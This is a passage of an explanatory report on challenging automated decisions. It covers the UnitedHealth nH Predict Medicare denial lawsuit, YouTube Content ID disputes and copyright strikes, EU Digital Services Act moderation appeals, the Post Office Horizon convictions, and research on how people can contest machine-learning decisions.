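Many people do not know they can take a dispute outside their insurance company. In a 2023 KFF survey of insured adults, 40 per cent thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51 per cent were unsure and 9 per cent thought they did not. Among people on Medicare, 58 per cent knew about this right, compared with 34 per cent of people with marketplace plans.

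Patients who know they can appeal may have only days to do so. According to the amended complaint, UnitedHealth told Glennette Kell on 14 September 2023 that it would stop covering her nursing home care on 16 September. She had pins in her leg after emergency surgery and could not walk. She appealed to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such denials, and won on 27 September. But UnitedHealth had sent her a second denial the day before, covering the period after the first. She received another notice on 5 October, appealed again and lost. She paid about $10,000 to stay. After another operation in November, her doctor referred her to a nursing home again, but she went home because she expected more denials.

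The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth instructs staff to issue a new denial immediately after each successful appeal. This lowers S in the first section's rule, because each successful appeal wins coverage only until the next denial but costs as much as the last. Even if every appeal had a 90 per cent chance of success, a patient who needed to win five in a row would have only a 59 per cent chance.

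Waiting for a ruling can also be expensive. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered his nursing home care for the first 20 days of July 2022 and then stopped. His family appealed without success and paid between $12,000 and $14,000 a month until he died the following July. Families who keep a patient in care during an appeal risk a bill this large, and many could not pay it even if they were likely to win.

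Going home carries medical risks. When UnitedHealth ended Carol Clemens's coverage in early January 2024, she could say only a few words and could not walk unaided. She had already appealed and lost, so she went home. She fell three days later, and within a week she was in hospital with a brain bleed. Darlene Buckner, who was recovering from open-heart surgery, won her appeal in a day, but the hospital had already discharged her. She needed a new referral and waited four more days for a place. The plaintiffs say her condition deteriorated in the meantime.

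A capable helper can make a denial easier to dispute. A hospital case worker filed Buckner's appeal. Frank Perry's wife, a physician, called UnitedHealth to dispute one denial, and the company eventually agreed to pay for inpatient rehabilitation. After about ten days, it issued another denial.

No court has ruled on whether these accounts are accurate. UnitedHealth denies some of the allegations and says it lacks the information to confirm others. The accounts also fit poorly with the 90 per cent figure, because Lokken and Clemens lost their appeals and Perry lost several. But people who won their appeals and received their care had less reason to join a lawsuit.

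### The case in court

People usually have to exhaust the Medicare appeals process before they can sue over a denial. After the insurer's decision, they must appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, ask it to reconsider, go to a hearing before an administrative law judge and finally appeal to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had completed the process. They argued that UnitedHealth made this impossible by issuing new denials to patients who won, so that they had to start over, and by paying the few claims that reached a judge.

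The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) held that the requirement to exhaust appeals before suing applied, but waived it. The judge reasoned that patients who went without care could suffer harm that later payment would not repair, and that the alleged tactics would make further appeals futile. At this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth used these tactics. It does prevent an insurer from avoiding judicial review by paying the most persistent patients. The Australian government tried a similar approach with Robodebt, recalculating individual debts to avoid a ruling.

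The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The remaining two are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. The case may therefore depend on who or what made the decisions, and the court could resolve it without establishing how many of them were medically wrong.

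In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to January 2017, including its analyses of nH Predict, its policies on post-acute claims, and pay and performance records for the staff involved. Becker's reports that the judge considered the older records relevant partly because a 2024 Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is evidence of a change in practice, but it does not show that the additional denials were wrong.

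UnitedHealth must also identify the medical directors and care coordinators involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. If those 300 are a random sample and independent doctors can review their medical records, the doctors could estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points. The judge refused the plaintiffs access to the software's source code and underlying medical guidelines, so it will be harder for them to find out why the software made a particular prediction. They can still look in the documents for a link between predictions and denials.

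In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs argue, among other theories, that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the clinician review they were promised (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Under this theory, the plaintiffs would not have to prove what care each patient needed. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing a price filed with a regulator by awarding damages. The plaintiffs cite an earlier case in which the doctrine did not apply because the company had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator.

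The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. When UnitedHealth filed its new answer on 4 September, the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, and the company was still arguing that the plaintiffs should have exhausted their appeals. By then estates or executors represented five of the eight patients in the case, up from two in April 2024.

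Other insurers face similar lawsuits. According to Potter, Humana also used nH Predict, so a patient who switched to Humana could have encountered the same predictions. Cigna is being sued over different software, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second.

### Software that writes appeals

Developers are now promoting AI tools that help patients and doctors appeal denials. KFF reports that such tools may also catch administrative errors before a claim is submitted and predict whether an insurer will pay. It gives no figures on how many patients use the tools or how often their appeals succeed, and does not describe how insurers respond to these appeals.

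A tool that drafts appeal letters lowers C, the cost of a dispute, and could help people too ill to write their own. It would do less for Kell, who appealed but faced repeated denials, or for a family that cannot afford to keep a patient in care while waiting for a ruling. An appeal's success would still depend on medical evidence, which the tool would have to get from the patient's records or doctor.

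The tools could also greatly increase the number of appeals. If customers appealed 5 per cent of marketplace denials, insurers would receive more than 4 million appeals a year instead of 263,000. They would have to hire more reviewers, take longer or automate part of the review. The overturn rate might fall even if the original decisions were no better, because people with weak cases would also find it easier to appeal.

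Insurers process claims with proprietary automated systems that the public knows little about. In June 2025 many of the largest insurers pledged to require prior authorisation less often and to be more open about decisions and appeals, but KFF found little information about specific changes. Some states have passed laws on AI in claims review, including rules requiring a person to be involved in denials. Such rules will protect patients only if that person is free to disagree with the software, and the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth's staff were not free to do so. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI, and the federal Medicare agency is testing AI for prior authorisation decisions in traditional Medicare.

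## Copyright strikes and content removals

Someone who disputes a copyright claim on YouTube and loses can end up worse off than if they had accepted it, because the dispute can lead to a penalty against their whole channel. By contrast, a patient who loses an appeal against an insurer still faces the same denial. In the first section's rule, the channel penalty is part of K, the risk of retaliation or further loss.

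### Claims and strikes

Most copyright enforcement on YouTube goes through Content ID, software that compares uploads with reference files from record labels, film studios and other rightsholders. When it finds a match, it places a claim on the video and then blocks the video, directs its advertising revenue to the rightsholder or only tracks its audience, depending on what the rightsholder chose in advance. Rightsholders took the revenue in over 90 per cent of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. A claim affects one video and does not result in a copyright strike.

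A removal request is a formal legal demand to take a video down. American law shields YouTube from liability for its users' infringements only if it acts on such requests and has a policy against repeat infringers. If YouTube considers a request valid, it removes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike. According to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, a strike expires after 90 days, though first-time recipients must also complete a short course. Someone with three strikes can lose their account and all their videos, and is not allowed to create new channels.

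Only 7,626 rightsholders had access to Content ID in 2025, and 4,454 used it. Anyone who owns a copyright can file a removal request through a web form, and almost 300,000 did.

### Who decides a dispute

An uploader who objects to a Content ID claim may go through four stages:

| Stage | Who decides | What the uploader must do | What the uploader risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The claimant, within 30 days | Give a valid reason, such as a licence, fair use or a mistaken match | The claim stays, or the claimant requests removal |
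| Appeal | The claimant again, within 7 days | Object again, in some cases after a one-time verification | Removal and a strike |
| Counter-notification | YouTube checks the form, then the claimant has 10 business days to show that it has taken legal action | Give a legal name and address, accept a court's jurisdiction and swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake | A lawsuit |
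| Lawsuit | A judge | Defend the case | Legal costs and damages |

The claimant reviews its own claim both at the first dispute and on appeal, and can file a removal request at any time, even in reply to the first dispute. YouTube says in *Dispute a Content ID claim* that it stays out because it does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine whether a use falls under an exception such as fair use, which in American law can cover criticism and parody.

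The deadlines do favour the uploader. If the claimant does not answer a dispute or an appeal in time, the claim lapses, and if the claimant does not take legal action after a counter-notification, the video goes back up. In Michigan and under Robodebt, by contrast, accused people who did not respond lost by default. YouTube also holds a disputed video's advertising revenue and pays it to whoever wins.

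A blocked video earns nothing while a dispute is pending, so YouTube lets eligible uploaders skip the first stage and appeal immediately. This cuts the longest wait for an answer from 30 days to 7, but a claimant who rejects an appeal must request the video's removal to keep its claim, so the uploader risks a copyright strike sooner.

The counter-notification is the most demanding option for an uploader. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* warns that the claimant receives a copy, a serious risk for an anonymous critic of the company that had the video removed. The uploader can pay a lawyer to file it instead. If the claimant sues, the video stays down while the case is pending, according to YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*.

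### How many people dispute, and who wins

Content ID made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51 per cent, and won 67 per cent of those disputes. Those who appealed after a rejection won 75 per cent of the time. According to TorrentFreak, 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rightsholder could continue only by suing, and fewer than 1 per cent of these led to a lawsuit.

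Uploaders contested 9.9 per cent of removals requested through the web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. They have more to gain from contesting a removal, because it takes down the video and brings a strike, whereas most Content ID claims leave the video online. People also misuse the web form more often than Content ID.

An uploader wins a Content ID dispute when the claimant releases the claim or lets the deadline pass. No neutral reviewer has found the claim wrong, and a claimant may abandon a valid claim because the video earns too little to bother with. The number of reversals is therefore an even less reliable minimum for wrong claims than Michigan's appeals were for wrong fraud findings.

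Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* follows the claims from the second half of 2023 through every stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Disputed | 4,180,335 | 0.4% |
| Rejected by the claimant | 1,405,147 | 34% |
| Appealed after rejection | 84,665 | 6% |

Another 94,343 uploaders went straight to an appeal, for a total of 179,008 appeals. Claimants rejected 81,833 of them. In 68,347 of those cases, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. The other 13,486 ended in a removal, and only 2,996 of those uploaders submitted a counter-notification.

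YouTube forwarded 21 per cent of the counter-notifications it received over removals from that period and rejected 76 per cent, because they lacked required details or did not explain why the uploader had a right to use the material. It correctly rejects the argument "I gave credit to the copyright owner", since credit is not permission. Over the same months, 86 per cent of the videos that people reported through the web form were removed. Many counter-notifications are no doubt hopeless, but an uploader who is in the right and explains it badly is rejected too.

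### How the penalty deters people who are right

Suppose a pianist named Lena posts her own performance of a Mozart sonata, and Content ID wrongly matches it to a record label's recording. She disputes the claim, and the label rejects the dispute. The video is worth $200 to her, and she thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of winning an appeal, which would take an hour that she values at $20. Her expected gain of $180 exceeds the value of her time, so she would appeal if nothing else were at stake.

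Lena already has two strikes, and her channel is worth $20,000. Her appeal has a 10 per cent chance of failing. In the 2023 figures, 16.5 per cent of failed appeals ended in a removal, so her risk of a third strike is about 1.65 per cent. If she lost the channel as a result, the expected loss would be $330. Adding the $20 cost of appealing brings the total to $350, against a benefit of $180, so she lets the label keep the claim even though she is almost certainly right.

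A penalty that depends on the channel's value is harshest for people who have spent years building one, whether or not their dispute is valid, while a pirate who opened a channel last week has nothing to lose by appealing.

YouTube has softened the penalty in several ways. A claimant can schedule a removal for seven days later, which gives the uploader time to withdraw the dispute. Channels in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme get seven days to act after a third strike, and YouTube postpones closing a channel while forwarded counter-notifications could still bring it below three strikes. Lena could continue her dispute, but she would have to give the label her address and risk a lawsuit. If she withdraws, she avoids the strike but the mistaken claim stays in place.

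The 68,347 uploaders who backed out after a failed appeal fit this account. But some of them presumably realised that the claimant was right, and the figures don't show how many were instead in Lena's position.

### Research on mistaken claims and removals

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), the best-known study of removal requests, examined a random sample from more than 100 million automated requests, most of them sent to Google to have pages removed from its search results. In about 1 request in 25, the material was not the work that the sender claimed to own. Nearly 30 per cent of requests were of questionable validity, though that does not mean the material was lawful. The study is a decade old and mostly concerns web search, so its rates do not carry over to YouTube.

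*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), reports an independent test of Content ID using uploads of recordings and compositions whose copyright status the team had established. The system generally recognised the music correctly, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because ownership information was incomplete or unverified. YouTube does not ask rightsholders when a copyright expires, so a claim on an old composition can continue after the copyright has expired.

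Even if a system flags half of the uploads that contain no protected music, far fewer than half of its claims may be wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 uploads, 900 contain protected music and 100 do not, and that the system flags 810 of the 900 and 50 of the 100. Then 50 of its 860 claims, about 6 per cent, are wrong. The true figure depends on how many lawful uploads resemble something in the database, which nobody has published. At 6 per cent, 2.5 billion claims would include 150 million wrong ones, more than ten times the number that uploaders disputed.

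One faulty reference file can produce thousands of mistaken copyright claims. Google describes a news channel that uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA.

Removal requests can also be dishonest. YouTube's reviewers rejected just over 6 per cent of web-form requests in late 2023 as likely false claims of ownership. Some senders wanted to silence political speech or criticism of a product, and others wanted to remove a competitor's videos. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, describes the same problem in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) and adds that people increasingly use AI to exploit the system.

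### Removed posts and banned accounts

A platform that moderates content under its own rules both alleges the violation and decides whether it occurred. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content.

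In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, Sarah Myers West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had posts or accounts taken down by platforms. Those who had not appealed gave reasons such as not knowing they could or not expecting it to help. The respondents had volunteered their stories to a website that documents online censorship, so they do not represent users in general. The survey also describes a period when users had few ways to object, before Facebook began accepting appeals over individual posts in 2018.

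Adding ways to appeal does not necessarily make users feel better treated. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment that tested several ways of appealing an automated moderation decision. None improved people's sense of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or control compared with having no appeal. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision, the use of automation, inconsistent enforcement and the whole idea of moderating such content. Reviewing a single decision cannot resolve those broader complaints. The experiment measured perceptions and did not test whether any of the designs would correct more mistakes.

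A TikTok user in Romania got a wrongful ban reversed in 2025. TikTok had suspended the account for hate speech, and in March the user took the case to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Ireland. According to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), TikTok gave it the post that had led to the ban in May, and the centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. The centre recommended restoring the post and deleting the strike against the account, and TikTok told the centre that it had complied.

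### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Romanian user relied on the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 20 requires platforms to offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months after a decision, and forbids them to decide complaints solely by automated means. People who report a post can also use this system if the platform leaves the post up. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to any certified outside body.

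Users pay such a body a nominal fee at most. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses has to cover the platform's costs only if they clearly acted in bad faith. Appeals Centre Europe is free for users and charges the platform for each case. RTÉ reports that a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board paid for the centre's launch, though the centre says it is independent of Meta.

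Bringing a case therefore costs the user little and does not lead to a strike, so both C and K are low. Enforcement is weak, because platforms must engage with the body in good faith but do not have to follow its decisions. Users who want a binding ruling must still go to court.

The Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the law took effect. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the very large platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025, which can be set beside the Appeals Centre's:

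| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases decided | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platforms themselves | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All outside bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all cases | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, cases where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

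Maynard suggests that the rate at the outside bodies is as high as 85.5 per cent either because stronger cases get that far or because platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions. A third possible explanation is that platforms do not respond. In 7,378 cases the Appeals Centre never received the content and ruled for the user by default. If other bodies do the same, much of the 85.5 per cent reflects such defaults. For the first half of 2025, the Commission gives a reversal rate of 52 per cent in closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

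Most of the cases behind the 59 per cent figure, over 2,100 of 2,907, concerned posts that someone wanted taken down rather than wrongful removals. The centre ruled against the platform in 63 per cent of those cases, and in 52 per cent of cases about removed posts.

Banned users are the least likely to get a real review. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but the centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 and overturned the suspension in 35 per cent of those. Platforms chose what to hand over, so these may have been the bans they could defend most easily. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. When a platform doesn't supply the content, the user wins by default, but the centre doesn't decide whether the ban was right, and the platform can ignore the ruling.

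Platforms often ignore reasoned rulings as well. The centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions in cases from three civil society groups, mainly about hate speech. It knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out, and it has no consistent figures for its other cases.

Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists 78 eligible YouTube disputes before the outside bodies in the first half of 2025, of which 12 ended in a reversal and none in YouTube's favour. When the Appeals Centre complained that year that it had received no content from YouTube, the company replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement. The centre does not take copyright cases, so none of this helps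 Lena.

Regulators can also put pressure on platforms' internal appeal systems. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. Fines can reach 6 per cent of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

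### Scale and abuse

Platforms argue that a dispute system anyone can use for free will attract people who know they are in the wrong. The Digital Services Act addresses this risk by letting a platform stop handling complaints from users who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. YouTube reversed its original decision in only 9.6 per cent of the complaints it decided in that period, compared with 56 per cent in the first half of the year. The low rate is consistent with many unfounded complaints, but also with hasty review. YouTube reported about 490,000 complaints in the first half and 7 million in the second, so it was probably counting different things.

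Penalties are a reasonable response to abuse, and the European rule applies them to people who repeatedly act in bad faith. A copyright strike, however, can follow a single honest dispute if the claimant rejects it.

The argument from scale is easier to test. Claimants rejected about 4.2 million Content ID disputes in 2025. If a neutral person spent half an hour on each, YouTube would need roughly 1,160 full-time reviewers. It already had more than 8,600 people working on moderation in mid-2025. The extra review would be expensive but possible for a system that had paid rightsholders over $12 billion by the end of 2024. YouTube's other objection is stronger, because a reviewer cannot see private licences and may misjudge fair use. But a reviewer could tell without seeing a licence that NASA's footage belongs to the public, or that Lena's recording does not belong to the label.

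## The Post Office Horizon convictions, and what it takes to prove a computer wrong

Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post office branches, could go to prison if they could not explain why a computer system called Horizon showed money missing. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, and in England and Wales it often prosecuted them as well.

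The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. The yearly average rose from about 8 to more than 50, which was a good reason to suspect the software.

### Two explanations for the same shortfall

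Suppose Horizon calculates that a branch should hold £30,000, but the sub-postmaster counts £26,000. She may have taken £4,000, or Horizon may have recorded a £4,000 deposit twice. The branch accounts look the same either way. Telling the two apart requires detailed transaction records and a list of the software's known faults. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept both. The Post Office could request records under its contract with Fujitsu, but an accused sub-postmaster had to ask the Post Office for them.

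Without those records, even an innocent person could expect to lose money by disputing a shortfall. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, disputed about £26,000 in the High Court without a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. Even with a 90 per cent chance of winning, he would have had an expected gain of £23,400 and an expected costs bill of £32,100. People facing criminal charges also risked prison, and some pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft.

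### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, English law required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that it was sound. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer-produced document as evidence only if there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use had made it inaccurate. The computer also had to have been operating properly, or any fault had to be one that did not affect the document.

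The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament did so in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Commission had reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in the data people enter. Some of Horizon's errors were neither, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the Commission's conclusions incorrect.

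Even software that rarely fails can produce a large share of false accusations, because prosecutors pick out the unusual results. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts each month, the software creates a false shortfall in 0.1 per cent of them, and 10 sub-postmasters steal. That makes 10 false shortfalls and 10 real ones, so half the people under suspicion are innocent.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. This was hard for sub-postmasters because often the only sign of a fault was the shortfall itself, which the prosecution treated as a sign of theft. In April 2025 PROBabLE Futures, a university research project on AI in criminal justice, argued that the burden of proof should move to prosecutors and software developers, partly because sub-postmasters had been unable to rebut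 the presumption.

It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, there is no known case involving a sub-postmaster in which anyone cited it. The judge in Castleton's case put the burden of proof on him because he had signed the accounts. Abolishing the presumption would therefore not have been enough. A prosecutor who has to prove that software worked can call the supplier's engineer to say so, and the defendant still needs the logs to test that testimony.

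### Bates, the quashed convictions and the inquiry

Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led 555 claimants in a civil case. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch records remotely. Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing, was central to the case. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving the claimants about £20,000 each.

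The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to explain. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024, so those people did not have to appeal.

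The Act did not cover cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports complaints about how slowly the department is reviewing those cases.

Fewer than 30 other cases involve Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said in March that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the outcome.

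A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data were always accurate. It also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

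### Reform through court rules

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about the presumption between January and April 2025. It noted that a revived section 69 could now cover text messages and emails, and that computer evidence is common in high-volume cases such as driving offences. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or fraud alerts, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, although a breathalyser also calculates its result, so the two groups will be hard to separate.

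Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have addressed the worry about volume. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable, so only contested evidence would have needed proof. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, added that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

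Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. The minister had persuaded Arbuthnot that she meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot gave her the benefit of the doubt but called leaving the presumption in place an absurdity.

Computer evidence does not appear in the minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026). *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee approved that day, leave the parts on expert and hearsay evidence unchanged. The committee also agreed that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, new rules could make prosecutors disclose error logs earlier but could not abolish the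 presumption that computers work correctly. Earlier disclosure might be the more useful change for someone in a sub-postmaster's position.

### Four levels of evidence against a model

In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could prove a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it. Freiesleben and colleagues take up a similar question about machine-learning models. They rank what a person might be able to show, from strongest to weakest:

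| Level | What the person can show | Enough to reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision got the facts wrong, for example because the applicant would have repaid | Yes |
| Epistemic contestability | The person's true data did not justify the decision | Yes |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about them or someone similar | No |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for them or someone similar | No |

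They argue that common explanation methods reach only the bottom two levels. One such method, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change that would have produced a different decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for slightly more money should not make anyone a better risk, so the model has made a mistake. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right.

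In a simplified version of the proof, a lender approves anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, but its model doubles the true chance for weak applicants. Someone with a 20 per cent chance scores 40 and is rightly refused. A similar applicant with a 26 per cent chance scores 52 and is wrongly approved. The first applicant has found a real error, but it benefits the second applicant.

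Another method, LIME, tests many small variations on a person's case and estimates whether each factor raises or lowers the score for cases like theirs. It may show that a higher income lowers someone's score. That is suspicious, but if the model estimates their chance of repaying at 80 per cent when it is really 60, a lender that approves anyone above 50 per cent still makes the right decision.

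A third method, Anchors, finds conditions that are nearly always enough to produce the model's decision in similar cases. These may conflict with a sensible rule, such as that people with ample savings should get loans. If they do, the model misjudges some people who meet both the Anchors conditions and the rule's, but the applicant may not be one of them. An applicant who does meet a rule that the lender accepts as sufficient has a much better case, though mostly because of the rule rather than the explanation.

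The loan of 1,344 is an extreme example. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately used an overfitted model, one that had learned quirks of its training data, and picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The model was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone (about 70 per cent). Better models should produce fewer such cases, but the logical point holds for them too.

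### One loan, three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues say three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. Suppose a lender approves loans when the chance of repayment is above 87 per cent, the threshold worked out in the section on credit scores. Its model gives an applicant, Priya, an 84 per cent chance, so the lender refuses her.

She might first show that equally good models disagree about her. If the lender trained 20 models by the same process, varying only arbitrary choices, 9 might approve her and 11 reject her. Her data can justify only one answer, so either 9 or 11 of the models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if her data are correct, the chance that a model drawn at random from such a process is wrong about her is at least the smaller share, here 45 per cent.

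The 45 per cent measures how unreliable the process is for Priya, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. If her data justify a refusal, the lender reached the right answer, even though nine of its models would have approved her. The guaranteed minimum can also never exceed 50 per cent, so it cannot by itself prove that a decision was more likely wrong than right. This evidence is still a good reason for a person to review the case, or for a policy of giving applicants the benefit of the doubt.

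Priya might instead find an error in her data. Her file lists monthly loan payments of 900, but she has paid off one loan and now pays 300. With the right figure, the same model scores her at 91 per cent. The lender can resist this evidence only by disputing her figure or questioning the model it relies on. If the corrected score were 86 per cent, she would have proved a mistake but would still be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their data and run the model with corrected figures.

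Finally, the data may be right but leave out something important. Suppose Priya has signed a contract for a much better job, and the model has no field for future employment. Of 100 applicants with her record, 84 repay. If 20 of the 100 have such a contract and 19 of those 20 repay, that is a repayment rate of 95 per cent, well above the threshold. Lending to those 20 would earn the lender 7,400, using the earlier section's figures of 600 earned on each repaid loan and 4,000 lost on each default.

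Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, the best possible decisions using more information are wrong no more often than the best possible decisions using less. But the lender has no model that includes job contracts and may not know the 95 per cent figure. Priya has to persuade an employee that the contract matters enough to override the score, and that employee needs the power to do so.

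The sub-postmasters needed the records of what had actually happened. Comparing models would have been useless, because Horizon was a single ledger with faults in it. Rerunning the same transactions might not have helped either, since an intermittent fault may not recur.

### Enough to reopen a case

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask for less evidence. They require only enough to trigger a review, rather than enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual can meet that standard. If a rejected job applicant learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, the employer should have to review the decision, even if race was not the main reason for it.

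This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set aside ethical objections such as discrimination. Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactuals as companies now provide them. Any decision has many true counterfactuals, and a company can choose a harmless one. Changing only race or only sex might not change the decision, even if changing both does. Ruling out discrimination would require testing every combination, which means 1,023 tests for 10 yes-or-no characteristics.

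Their example of wrong data is a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio and gave a threshold she already meets. Showing her the bank's record would be simpler and more reliable, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend doing so.

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose and run a limited number of tests themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. People may need that help because they can know everything about their own lives without knowing which facts matter. The proposal fits the finding from Chennai and Boston, described in the first section, that intermediaries did most to make a challenge possible.

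In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined the outcomes of 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms. Challengers with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Detailed explanations made no visible difference. Challengers who had one but no access to evidence lost all four of their cases.

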